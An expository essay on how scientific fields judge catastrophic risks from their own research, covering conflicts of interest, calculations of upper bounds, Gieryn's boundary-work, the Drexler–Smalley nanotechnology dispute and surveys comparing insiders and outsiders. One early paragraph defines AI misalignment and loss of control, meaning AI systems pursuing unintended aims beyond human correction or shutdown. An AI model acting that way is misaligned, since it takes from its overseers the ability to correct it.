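# How research communities assess catastrophic risks arising from their own work

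## What does it mean for a research field to judge the dangers of its own work?

Scientists who start a new line of research are often the first people able to tell whether it could cause a disaster. Since the 1940s, physicists, biologists and computer scientists have had to ask whether their own experiments or machines might kill very large numbers of people, and a few have had to ask whether their work might end human life. Those who knew enough to answer were usually also those who wanted to continue the work.

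Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, argues that when a court reviews an experiment at the edge of knowledge, the only people able to give an expert opinion on its safety are often taking part in it. Half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN, the laboratory near Geneva, and the other half, Johnson writes, are an extended network of their friends and acquaintances. A judge who excludes everyone with a tie to the experiment may have no experts left to consult. Scientific academies face the same problem when choosing experts for a panel. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* (2026) accepts that the most competent people in a field often hold positions that look like conflicts of interest, and it calls for case-by-case decisions instead of fixed rules.

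A *catastrophic risk* is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. The U.S. Code similarly defines global catastrophic risk by events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and it reserves "existential risk" for human extinction. Some philosophers use "existential risk" much more broadly. Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out in *Democratising Risk* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes even a future in which humanity lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Anyone who assesses risk in that sense has to judge both whether an accident can happen and what makes a future worthwhile, and a physicist or virologist has special knowledge only of the first question.

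A *self-assessment* is people's judgement of a danger their own work would cause. A *stake* is anything an assessor gains or loses by the verdict, such as funding, pay, status, freedom to work or consistency with past beliefs. Money is the easiest stake to see, but the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for American medicine, also includes professional advancement, personal recognition and favours to colleagues among the interests that can distort judgement. It treats a conflict of interest as a fact about someone's situation, whether or not it has influenced their judgement. Pointing one out is therefore not an accusation of dishonesty.

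Researchers' interests can also bias them towards alarm, because people whose salaries depend on studying a danger have a reason to want others to believe in it. Cremer and Kemp report that institutions studying existential risk have received hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropic funding, and that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million in grants concerning potential risks from AI.

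In artificial intelligence, the argument is mostly about *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that misalignment makes loss of control more likely. But *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption from AI could make people lose control even if no AI system gains it.

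### Five forms of self-assessment

Researchers can say how dangerous their work is by publishing a technical calculation, sitting on an expert panel, agreeing to a moratorium, holding a conference, signing a statement, or answering a survey. Readers learn something different from each.

A technical calculation uses theory and measurement to work out whether a disaster could happen and, in some cases, how probable it could be at most. For the first atomic bomb physicists argued that the feared chain reaction could not reasonably be expected, without putting a probability on it; for particle colliders they later calculated upper limits on the risk. The great merit of a calculation is that a competent stranger can check it line by line, whatever the motives of the person who wrote it. But its result holds only on the condition that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008),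 in *Probing the Improbable*, write this out. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the report has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The chance of both is one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the reported one. The flaw may lie in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the arithmetic. American weapons designers understood the theory well enough when they tested the Castle Bravo bomb in 1954, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8.

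To estimate how common such flaws are, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The rate may be lower in physics. They admit that nobody has much idea of the other number in the formula, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw. The formula therefore gives good reason to distrust a very small probability, but it is a poor way to find the correct one.

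An expert panel's report brings in more disciplines and reviewers, but it records what the group could agree to print without showing how firmly each member believed it. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, yet its disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual in the writing and advisory groups. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues report an unresolved disagreement in which some experts find such scenarios implausible and others find them likely enough to deserve attention. Who sits on the panel also matters. US law, in the text published by the Office of Research Integrity, requires the National Academies to do their best to keep people with relevant conflicts of interest off their committees, but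 it allows an exception where the Academies disclose the conflict and judge it "unavoidable", because sometimes nobody else knows the subject.

A *moratorium* is an agreed pause in a line of research while people examine its dangers. Researchers sacrifice something by pausing, so a pause is better evidence of sincerity than signing a statement. It is weak evidence of how large they think the danger is, because they may believe the work is hazardous, be unable to rule out a hazard, or hope that visible restraint will keep regulators away. A conference can reach a verdict only on the questions its organisers put to it. Sundaram (2023) notes in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that the organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda.

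People can sign a public statement because they think its subject is worth worrying about, even if they do not believe everything in the text. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) examined why people signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The researchers sent 143 emails to early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents signed because they wanted developers to slow down, or regulators and the public to pay attention. The sample is small and leans towards people willing to talk, so we cannot infer from it what share of all the signatories felt this way. We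 also cannot tell from a list of names how many people read the letter and declined to sign.

Surveys avoid some of these problems. Respondents answer separately and usually anonymously, so a survey can show the spread of opinion that a joint text hides. But the results depend on who replies and how the question is worded. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, a review of five historical cases, the median estimate in one survey of AI researchers for the chance of catastrophic outcomes such as human extinction ranged from 5% to 10%, depending on how the question was framed. Respondents also take only a few seconds to answer and don't have to give reasons.

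A professional body's position can differ from its members' views for ordinary reasons. The drafters need wording that people who disagree can all accept, they know that officials and journalists will read it, and they have the field's reputation to protect. The result may sound more worried than the members are. The biochemist Paul Berg chaired the committee that asked for the recombinant DNA moratorium. In 2015, in remarks that AI Impacts quotes, he recalled that its members privately thought the experiments carried little or no risk, but "nobody could say zero risk". The result may also sound less worried than the members are. Johnson recounts that a senior CERN official told a reporter that staff had instructions to call the probability of a collider disaster zero rather than very small.

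### Why bias is hard to measure

A field *understates* a risk when it judges the risk to be lower than the evidence available at the time supported, and *overstates* it when it judges the risk to be higher. Weather forecasters are easy to check for these errors by looking at all the days on which they gave a 10% chance of rain and seeing whether it rained on about a tenth of them, but nobody can do this for an event that has never happened.

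A long record without disaster might seem to be an adequate substitute. Suppose one group of experts puts the annual chance of catastrophe from some activity at one in a thousand, and another puts it at one in a million. An observer initially finds the two estimates equally credible, then watches the years go by.

| Years without disaster | Chance of this if the risk is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of this if the risk is 1 in 1,000,000 | Observer's confidence in the lower figure |
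|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9999% | 50.02% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 99.995% | 51% |
| 500 | 60.6% | 99.95% | 62% |
| 3,000 | 5.0% | 99.7% | 95% |

Fifty years without a catastrophe, longer than most scientific careers, raise the observer's confidence in the second group's lower estimate only from 50% to 51%. Yet the two estimates imply very different numbers of *expected deaths*, which are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. If the catastrophe would kill all of roughly 8 billion people, expected deaths are 8 million a year on the first group's estimate and 8,000 on the second's. A single disaster would nearly settle the disagreement, because it is a thousand times more probable on the first estimate, but only after the deaths had occurred.

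For disasters that would kill everyone, even the bottom row of the table may be too generous. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that the Earth's long survival cannot show such events to be rare, because observers exist only in places that have escaped them, however common they are. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid this problem by using the Earth's relatively late formation among planets, and calculated that outside causes produce at most one such catastrophe per billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* argues that, under their own assumptions, the date at which the Earth formed provides no information about the rate of catastrophes.

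When the absence of disaster is evidence about a risk, it gives only an upper bound. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, stresses that such a bound is not an estimate. If a risk above a certain size would have left traces that astronomers ought to see, and they see none, the risk is probably below that size. Nobody can say how far below, and the risk may be zero. A critic who quotes the upper bound as though it were the risk therefore overstates the danger, while a researcher who offers it as reassurance has to explain why the work should go ahead even if the risk were that high.

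### Four yardsticks

Since there is no track record to consult, anyone judging a field's past assessments has to make do with partial substitutes. Four are useful.

*Later knowledge* sometimes settles whether the feared mechanism exists. It is the firmest check available on a one-off question, but it can be unfair, because an assessor can be badly wrong and still have reasoned well from what was known at the time. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old, which is too low by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because nobody had yet discovered radioactive heating.

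Accident frequencies are available where a technology exists in many copies and fails in small ways. When a method of estimating risk also predicts smaller, more common accidents, Ord and colleagues recommend comparing those predictions with the number that occurred. This test works only to the extent that large accidents have the same causes as small ones and operators report the small ones honestly. It cannot be used for the first event of its kind.

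Insiders' estimates of a danger can be compared with those of people who have no stake in the work, and Kent wants such people in the debate well before any risky experiment begins. If insiders rate a danger much lower than equally informed outsiders do, that is a reason for suspicion. But it is hard to know whether the outsiders are equally informed. They may disagree with insiders because they are free of the insiders' interests or because they have misunderstood the physics, and we can't tell which from the gap alone. Some outsiders will also have stakes of their own, as the funding of risk scholars shows.

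The last yardstick is *whether the reasoning was sound on the evidence then available*. A judge would check whether the assessors stated their assumptions, whether they allowed for a mistake in their own argument, and whether any finding could have stopped the work or the analysis was, as Kent fears, an exercise in justifying a foregone conclusion. Johnson suggests looking at the structure of the argument too. Bias won't persuade a scientist that 2 + 2 = 5, but a long chain of reasoning requires many choices of assumption and data, and a preference can influence each one. Of the four yardsticks, this comes closest to what understatement and overstatement mean, since both depend on the evidence of the time. It is also the hardest to apply, because the judge must be able to follow the technical argument, which often means coming from the field or near it, and must disregard how things turned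 out.

### Wrong estimates and wrong decisions

A risk assessment usually informs a decision, and either can be wrong without the other. For example, a laboratory might be planning an experiment that, on the best available evidence, has a one in 10,000 chance of releasing a germ that would kill a million people. That is 100 expected deaths, so the director delays the work for a year to build better containment. Later research shows that the germ could never have spread. The estimate was too high and the delay saved nobody, but the decision was still right if avoiding 100 expected deaths was worth a year's delay. On the same assumption, a director who had gone ahead without precautions would have made the wrong decision and been lucky. Berg said in 2007 that the biologists had overestimated the risks of recombinant DNA, but that it had been sensible to be prudent when they had no data.

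Delaying research also has a downside. Kent grants that research may lead to discoveries that save many lives, and that a fair assessment would have to weigh these against the risk. Estimates of both will be rough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is normal in risk management, where probabilities are often contested and come from experts' qualitative judgement, and that people must use them anyway whenever doing nothing is one of the options.

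If a tiny probability of a vast harm can justify a precaution, then anyone who can describe a large enough harm can forbid anything. Philosophers call this worry "Pascal's mugging". Ord and colleagues answer it with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it will not destroy the world, but no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two fears cancel out. A danger deserves attention when there is a plausible mechanism on one side only. This answer is sensible, though the people best placed to judge whether a mechanism is plausible will often be the specialists whose work is in question. But knowing how nuclei behave gives a physicist no special authority to decide how many expected deaths an experiment is worth. Kent wants general agreement on the acceptable limit before anyone calculates whether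 a particular experiment meets it.

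## Why would scientists describe their own field as safer, or more dangerous, than it is?

When scientists tell the public how dangerous their work is, they also describe what kind of work it is, who understands it and who ought to control it. Governments base budgets and regulations partly on these descriptions. The American sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied how scientists choose them. His theory suggests why a field might understate some dangers and overstate others without anyone lying, although he was not writing about catastrophes.

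### Gieryn's theory of boundary-work

Philosophers have long looked for a feature that separates science from other ways of seeking knowledge, which they call the problem of demarcation. Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if evidence could in principle refute it. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed instead to scientific norms, such as disinterestedness and organised scepticism. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, observes that while scholars argue about where the line falls, other people draw it every day. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. Because money and authority go to those who count as scientists, Gieryn examined how scientists describe science when they want something from the public or politicians. He found that they attribute selected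 characteristics to science to set it apart from some other activity, which they present as non-science, and he called this *boundary-work*.

Sociologists already had two explanations of why professions describe themselves in flattering ways. According to *strain theories*, associated with Talcott Parsons, people adopt an ideology to cope with conflicting demands on them. According to *interest theories*, associated with Karl Marx and Karl Mannheim, people use an ideology to win power or advantage. A business leader's talk of public service might ease a real conflict between profit and wider values, or it might justify privilege. Gieryn follows the anthropologist Clifford Geertz in arguing that such talk can do both. In his account, strains within science produce several descriptions of it, each partly true: science is theoretical and empirical, pure and applied, open for anyone to check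 and intelligible only to experts. Scientists' interests then guide which description they present on a given occasion.

The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, for example, wanted more public money for science and faced competition from the Church and the engineers. He called science empirical and useful when comparing it with religion, but theoretical when comparing it with engineering. In the latter case, he said that science, like Homer's *Iliad*, needed no practical uses to justify it.

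Boundary-work can serve three goals, in Gieryn's account. One is to *expand* a profession's authority into territory that another profession holds, and here scientists heighten the contrast between themselves and their rivals. As scientific adviser on Britain's lighthouses, Tyndall complained that the engineers had closed their minds to new ideas and that good policy needed more fundamental research. (The government sided with the engineers.)

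A profession may also want to *monopolise* authority by excluding people who claim to belong to it, whom its members call "pseudo", "deviant" or "amateur". In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists did this to phrenologists, who claimed to read a person's character from bumps on the skull. The phrenologist George Combe told audiences to observe nature and judge for themselves, and his opponents replied that only trained people could judge claims about the brain. Edinburgh University denied Combe its chair of Logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused him a phrenological section.

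The goal of boundary-work most directly relevant to risk is *protecting autonomy*, which scientists do when someone threatens to regulate them. According to Gieryn, they then use boundary-work to exempt members of their profession from responsibility for the consequences of their work "by putting the blame on scapegoats from outside".

Gieryn's example is a September 1982 report by a National Academy of Sciences panel. Officials in the Reagan administration believed the Soviet Union was building up its military partly by exploiting American science, and wanted tighter controls on what scientists could publish. That August the Defense Department had blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due to be read at an optics conference in San Diego. The panel, whose members came from science, industry and government, agreed that a great deal of military technology had reached the Soviet Union, but concluded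 that open scientific communication had contributed only "a very small part". The main channels were legal purchases of equipment, espionage, illegal trade and resale through other countries. The panel described university research as producing knowledge for its own sake, not "know-how" that anyone could turn directly into hardware. It therefore wanted no restrictions on any area of university research.

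The same panel also argued that American military and technological leadership rested on science, that controls would slow innovation, and that the country would be safer if it gave scientists better facilities. It pointed out that federal funding for universities had levelled off about 15 years earlier. So the panel separated basic research from weapons when discussing controls but linked the two when discussing funding. Gieryn does not consider this a contradiction, since basic knowledge can eventually lead to military products. He leaves the public and legislators to debate whether the recommendations were good for national security, and says only that they served scientists' professional interests well.

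### What the theory implies about risk claims

Gieryn makes no predictions about risk estimates, but some follow if we treat dangerousness as another characteristic that scientists can attribute to their own work or to others'.

A field defending its autonomy has a reason to understate the danger of its own work, and it can do so while admitting that a danger exists. The 1982 panel agreed that the leak of technology was serious but said it was happening outside the universities, much as nuclear experts might blame an accident on the operators rather than the reactor's design. A reader looking for this bias should therefore check where a field places the danger as well as how large it says the danger is.

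The monopoly goal has more to do with who gets to speak. Someone who claims to belong to a field while warning that it could kill everyone threatens its reputation and funding, and the easiest reply is that this person does not belong. Exclusion can also change what the experts appear to believe. Suppose 10 of 100 specialists consider a danger serious, and their colleagues stop counting five of them as specialists. The share of worried experts falls from 10% to about 5%, although nobody has changed their mind. Disputes over who counts as an AI expert could likewise raise or lower the share who appear worried.

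Scientists who want their field to grow can have a reason to overstate a danger. If only one field can manage a certain danger, a larger danger brings that field more money and authority. The 1982 panel's warning about American technological leadership fit this pattern because the remedy was more support for science, but that does not show that the panel exaggerated.

If these inferences are right, a field is likely to play down dangers whose remedy is control by outsiders and play up dangers whose remedy is more of its own work. A field can do both at once, as the 1982 panel did.

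### Drexler, Smalley and nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is a good test of the monopoly prediction because Eric Drexler, the engineer who made the word famous, also warned that the technology could destroy life on Earth. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described "assemblers", tiny machines that would build objects with atomic precision, including copies of themselves. He expected them to bring enormous wealth and much longer lives, but he feared that if they copied themselves uncontrollably, they could consume everything and leave the planet covered in "grey goo". Drexler considered the technology inevitable, so he urged society to prepare for it and co-founded the Foresight Institute for that purpose.

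In *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, Granqvist and Laurila (2011) followed American nanotechnology from 1986 to 2005 through interviews, newsletters, congressional hearings, newspapers and the journal *Science*. They found that most scientists at first ignored Drexler or took his ideas for science fiction. During the 1990s, chemists and physicists adopted the word "nanotechnology" but broadened it to cover almost any research on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. They also borrowed Drexler's talk of revolution. A pioneering physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that researchers seeking a federal programme had engaged in "hyping way beyond Drexler". A lobbyist explained that biomedical budgets were growing quickly while those for physics and chemistry stagnated, and that nanotechnology was a way to get Congress excited about the physical sciences.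 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000.

Fear of the technology then began to threaten its funding. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that nanotechnology and other new technologies might wipe out humanity. Scientists had recently watched the European public turn against genetically modified crops. That November, the biophysicist Steven Block told *Science* that "the research community needs to divorce itself from the lunatic fringe." The Foresight Institute received no federal funding. Its president, Christine Peterson, testified to Congress about the social effects of nanotechnology in April 2003, but no futurists took part in the Initiative's main workshop on the same subject that December.

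So scientists used the futurists' excitement to win a programme, then disowned the futurists once it existed. López (2004), in *Bridging the Gaps*, found that nanotechnologists often used the label "science fiction" to place Drexler outside real science. Yet López also found Drexler's storytelling devices in a book co-edited by Mihail Roco, who directed the Initiative. An objection to speculation itself would have applied to Roco's book too. All this roughly fits the monopoly prediction.

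But Drexler's opponents also had technical objections. The best known came from Richard Smalley, a former admirer of Drexler who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. Smalley said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his interest in nanotechnology, and he spoke at Foresight conferences in 1995 and 1997. In 2001, he wrote in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* that the "simple answer" to how soon Drexler's robots would arrive was "never."

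Smalley's article describes two problems with a machine that would control every atom in a chemical reaction. The "fat fingers" problem is that a reaction involves many atoms close together, so the machine would need more "fingers" than could fit into the space. The "sticky fingers" problem is that atoms would cling to the fingers, which often could not release them in the right spot.

Drexler replied in an open letter, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the exchange that followed in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler wrote that he had never proposed gripping individual atoms. He argued that an assembler would position reactive molecules and let them react, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the structures that make proteins in cells) already do precise chemistry without fingers.

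Smalley answered that assemblers using something like enzymes would need water, and chemistry in water cannot make silicon, steel or most of the other materials of modern industry. Assemblers that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knows how to do. Drexler responded that his factories would contain no enzymes. Mechanical arms would hold the reacting molecules in place and keep unwanted ones away, so the right reaction would happen reliably, and his book *Nanosystems* gave the supporting analysis. Smalley granted that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one, because the atoms have to follow a particular path through a great many possible arrangements and a robot arm controls only a few directions of movement. He thought the list of products anyone could reliably make this way would be "very, very short".

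Neither man won this argument. Smalley's original "fingers" objections were to a machine that Drexler had not proposed, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a work sympathetic to Drexler, adds that they applied to mechanical chemistry, not self-replication. Smalley's later objection was much better because he asked which reactions would work, and Drexler answered with theory but no demonstration. But Smalley went too far when he took the lack of a working strategy as a sign that Drexler privately agreed with him.

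A US National Research Council committee examined the question soon afterwards, and its report, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), contains evidence for both sides. Researchers had already used the tip of a scanning microscope to drive every step of a simple organic reaction, and the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis does not work in a watery environment, contrary to Smalley's general claim that enzymes do. But the committee saw a "gulf" between what many scientists envisaged and the popular idea of building computers or houses cheaply from molecules. A factory that did this would need very high speed, nearly perfect energy efficiency and very few errors.

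Errors accumulate. If each part has a one in a million chance of going wrong and nothing corrects mistakes, a device with a million parts comes out perfect about 37% of the time, and one with ten million parts about once in 22,000 attempts. Drexler's designs relied on redundancy to avoid this, and the committee noted that engineered systems and living cells both have ways of correcting errors. In *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the Foresight Institute welcomed the committee's suggestion of "proof-of-principle studies". The committee would hardly have suggested such studies if it had considered assemblers plainly impossible. The evidence at the time did not justify the claim that assemblers could "never" be built, or Drexler's claim that they were "inevitable".

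Boundary-work may explain part of the quarrel, since Smalley certainly had a stake in it, but that stake has no bearing on whether a robot arm can steer a reaction. He was a leading advocate of the federal programme, and Baum reports his belief that talk of dangers threatened public support. Salon's *Nano Inc. vs. Nano Think* (2003) described him as trying to turn nanoscience into a business. He ended the exchange by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

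However, Garfinkel (1990), a science journalist with a chemistry degree, challenged the technical basis of Drexler's proposals ten years before the federal programme began and brought in money. The stakes therefore explain why scientists' criticism became so much louder after 2000 better than they explain its content. Scientists also drew attention to the possible toxicity of nanoparticles, including the fullerenes and carbon nanotubes that Smalley himself studied. They would not have done that if they had simply wanted their field to look harmless, although toxicity is a danger that the same laboratories could study and manage.

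Drexler also had interests, and his argument fits the expansion prediction fairly closely because it made the danger a reason to fund his own speciality. He told Smalley that the potential for abuse made vigorous American research imperative, and that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to "unilateral disarmament". *Bounding an emerging technology*, a case study of the dispute, describes boundary-work by both men and adds that the media turned ambiguous uncertainties into two irreconcilable positions.

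Drexler later changed his emphasis. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) announced a paper in which he argued that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. He still held that runaway replicators were possible in theory, so he was not conceding that Smalley had been right about the risk. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" from more serious concerns, including powerful non-replicating weapons. Granqvist and Laurila report that he and Peterson also wanted to say less about self-replication so that people would take their institute seriously. We can't tell how much of the change in Drexler's message came from the engineering and how much from the hostility. In a later edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wrote that molecular manufacturing had been "a taboo subject for a decade"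 in the United States. If he is right, we can infer little about what other researchers believed from their silence during those years.

### Two objections

A theory that explains both reassurance and alarm is hard to refute. The nanoscientists rejected Drexler's warning, and a sociologist can call that monopoly or the defence of autonomy. If they had embraced it and asked for money to prevent grey goo, a sociologist could have called that expansion. Gieryn's own paper records a similar complaint about phrenology from its critic Francis Jeffrey, who said that its equivocations let it "often escape from direct refutation". Gieryn does not remove the difficulty, because he presents three cases that illustrate boundary-work but does not count the occasions when scientists had a motive for it and refrained.

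The theory is testable if we identify the scientists' goal before looking at their claim about risk. Someone who knew in early 2000 that nanoscientists had just won a large public programme, and that it depended on public goodwill, could have predicted that they would distance themselves from someone making frightening predictions about their field. This is weak support for the theory, because it is a single successful prediction made in hindsight. The theory would be doubtful if fields under threat of regulation regularly blamed their own members for a danger and asked outsiders to control them, without gaining money or authority.

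The other objection is that people with a motive for making a claim can still be right. The Edinburgh anatomists had reputations and university posts to protect from the phrenologists, but they were right about phrenology. When the philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men, he found the opposite, and Combe replied that phrenology was not an exact science. Combe also compared himself to Galileo, but he was wrong, so a field's decision to exclude someone is poor evidence that the person is right.

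But a stake does affect how much a bare assurance should change a reader's mind. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that some line of research is seriously dangerous. An expert with nothing to gain would call the research safe 95% of the time if it is safe, and 20% of the time if it is dangerous. If this expert says "safe", the reader should lower the chance of danger to about 2%. Another expert, whose career depends on the research, would call it safe 98% of the time if it is safe and 80% of the time if it is dangerous. If this expert says "safe", the reader should lower the chance only to about 8%. In this example, the stake makes the assurance very weak evidence of safety, but not evidence of danger. An argument that the reader can check is equally strong whoever makes it, which is why Smalley's question about which reactions would work deserves an answer regardless of his business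 plans.

Gieryn writes that nobody can accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the 1982 panel of "bad faith", because science really is both pure and applied, theoretical and empirical. In his view, the public would have to be very gullible and the scientists very cynical for these descriptions to be inventions that served only professional interests. But scientists who believe everything they say can still mislead the public about a danger by choosing which truths to stress.

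## Do people who work in a field rate its dangers lower than outsiders do?

If having a stake in a technology changes how dangerous scientists believe it is, those who earn their living from it should think it safer than equally trained colleagues who don't. Social scientists have looked for this difference among toxicologists, physicists, biologists and nanotechnologists. They usually find it, but it is often modest and sometimes reversed, and a survey taken at one time cannot show what causes it. Because these surveys concern ordinary dangers such as cancer, pollution and nuclear waste, they are only indirect evidence of how experts judge catastrophic risks.

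### Comparing scientists by employer and discipline

Toxicologists often test whether a chemical causes cancer by giving it to rats and mice, and then have to decide how far the results apply to people. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic) summarises a survey of 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 members of the public in Portland, Oregon, first published in 1992, when Neil's surname was Kraus. One statement in the survey was that if a study finds evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, "we can be reasonably sure" that it will cause cancer in humans. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) reports how Canadian toxicologists responded to the same statement, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reports how British ones did. The table gives the share who agreed.

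| Country | Toxicologists who replied | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 170 | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | 150 | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | 312 | 30% | 39% | 35% |

Toxicologists in industry agreed least often in all three countries. The gap between industry and universities was 27 percentage points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The smallest Canadian group had 37 people, and chance alone could explain either of the two smaller gaps, but it is less likely to explain why all three are in the same direction.

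Industrial toxicologists generally trusted animal tests at least about as much as academics did. In Canada, 68% of them agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, close to the 72% of academics who did. In Britain, 52% of industrial toxicologists agreed, compared with 37% of academics. Their confidence fell below the academics' only when the statement mentioned evidence of cancer.

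The toxicologists' lower confidence in animal studies when the statement mentioned cancer may reflect bias against unwelcome results, but it could also have a scientific basis. About 86% of the British toxicologists thought that animal studies overstate the danger to humans because some chemicals cause cancer only through the effects of very high doses. Someone who believes this can trust animal tests in general and doubt a finding of cancer without being inconsistent. Commercial interest also doesn't explain why confidence fell among British government toxicologists, who had no products to sell.

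The British answers about other hazards cast doubt on the idea that employers' interests alone explain the difference. Academics were considerably more likely than industrial toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk in workplace chemicals and prescription drugs, as we would expect if employers' interests mattered. But they were also more likely to see such a risk in alcohol and suntanning, which few chemical companies have a reason to defend. Perhaps people who work in industry worry less about hazards of every kind. Sex may also explain part of the difference, since women rated 27 of the 29 hazards higher than men did and made up 38% of the academics but only 23% of those in industry.

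In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) compared the opinions of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear energy and its waste. Life scientists saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and they objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented. Respondents at universities or in state and local government also saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories. This difference remained after allowing for field, so industry hiring more engineers can't explain it.

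Nanotechnology has a similar division between people who make new materials and people who study what the materials do to the body. Maria Powell of the University of Wisconsin–Madison interviewed both kinds of scientist at an American research university. According to Physics Today's *The larger world of nano*, none of the nanoscientists, who were mostly physicists and chemists, said they were particularly worried, and several said their colleagues weren't either. Most of the scientists who might later study the health effects feared new and possibly substantial risks. The disagreement was largely about whether nanomaterials are new. Existing safety data may be good enough if nanomaterials are just small pieces of familiar substances, but it may not be if their size makes them behave differently.

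*Risks as a point of view*, a study of how specialists think about nanotechnology, suggests that their training affects how they see its dangers more than their job does. In the larger of the two surveys it covers, physicists and chemists thought mainly of opportunities, while toxicologists, life scientists and social scientists thought of both benefits and risks. A specialist's role in nanotechnology made no difference.

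### When insiders worry more than the public

A few years after Powell's interviews, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues put identically worded questions to 1,015 American adults and 363 nanotechnology researchers chosen from the roughly 1,000 most cited in the field (*Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, 2007). The public was more worried about five of the seven dangers listed, including lost privacy, lost jobs and Drexler's self-replicating robots. The researchers were more worried about the other two. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists*, more than 30% of them were concerned about human health, compared with 20% of the public, and 20% expected new forms of pollution, compared with 15%.

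Scheufele and colleagues explain this partly by what each group had heard. Scientists and officials had been debating the lack of research on the safety of nanomaterials, but newspapers had given the debate little coverage. Scheufele said the scientists were saying "we don't know" rather than reporting problems. So insiders do not always rate a danger lower, and knowing more can make them more worried. The result still fits the idea that researchers play up dangers whose remedy is more of their own work. Most of the researchers did not share either worry.

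Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones did not separate expertise from social differences that also affect how people see risk. For example, more than three quarters of the Canadian toxicologists were men, and Neil and colleagues found that men and better educated people in the general public were somewhat less concerned about chemicals.

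*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, compares what appears to be the nuclear waste survey's sample of 1,011 scientists from Colorado and New Mexico with four other groups. Sandia National Laboratories, which develops nuclear weapons for the US government, funded the work. Only 25% of the scientists saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk in permanent storage of the waste, compared with 56% of the public and 69% of Sierra Club members. Scientific knowledge alone does not seem to explain the difference, because only 27% of state legislators saw that much risk, and few of them can have been experts on radiation.

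But Rowe and Wright's first conclusion is too strong for some of the toxicology results. In a national sample of Americans, fewer than a quarter recognised that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical does not make cancer likely. More than four fifths of Canadian toxicologists rejected the idea that an exposed person "will probably get cancer some day". The toxicologists were right, because the dose matters a great deal. Sex and social class are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

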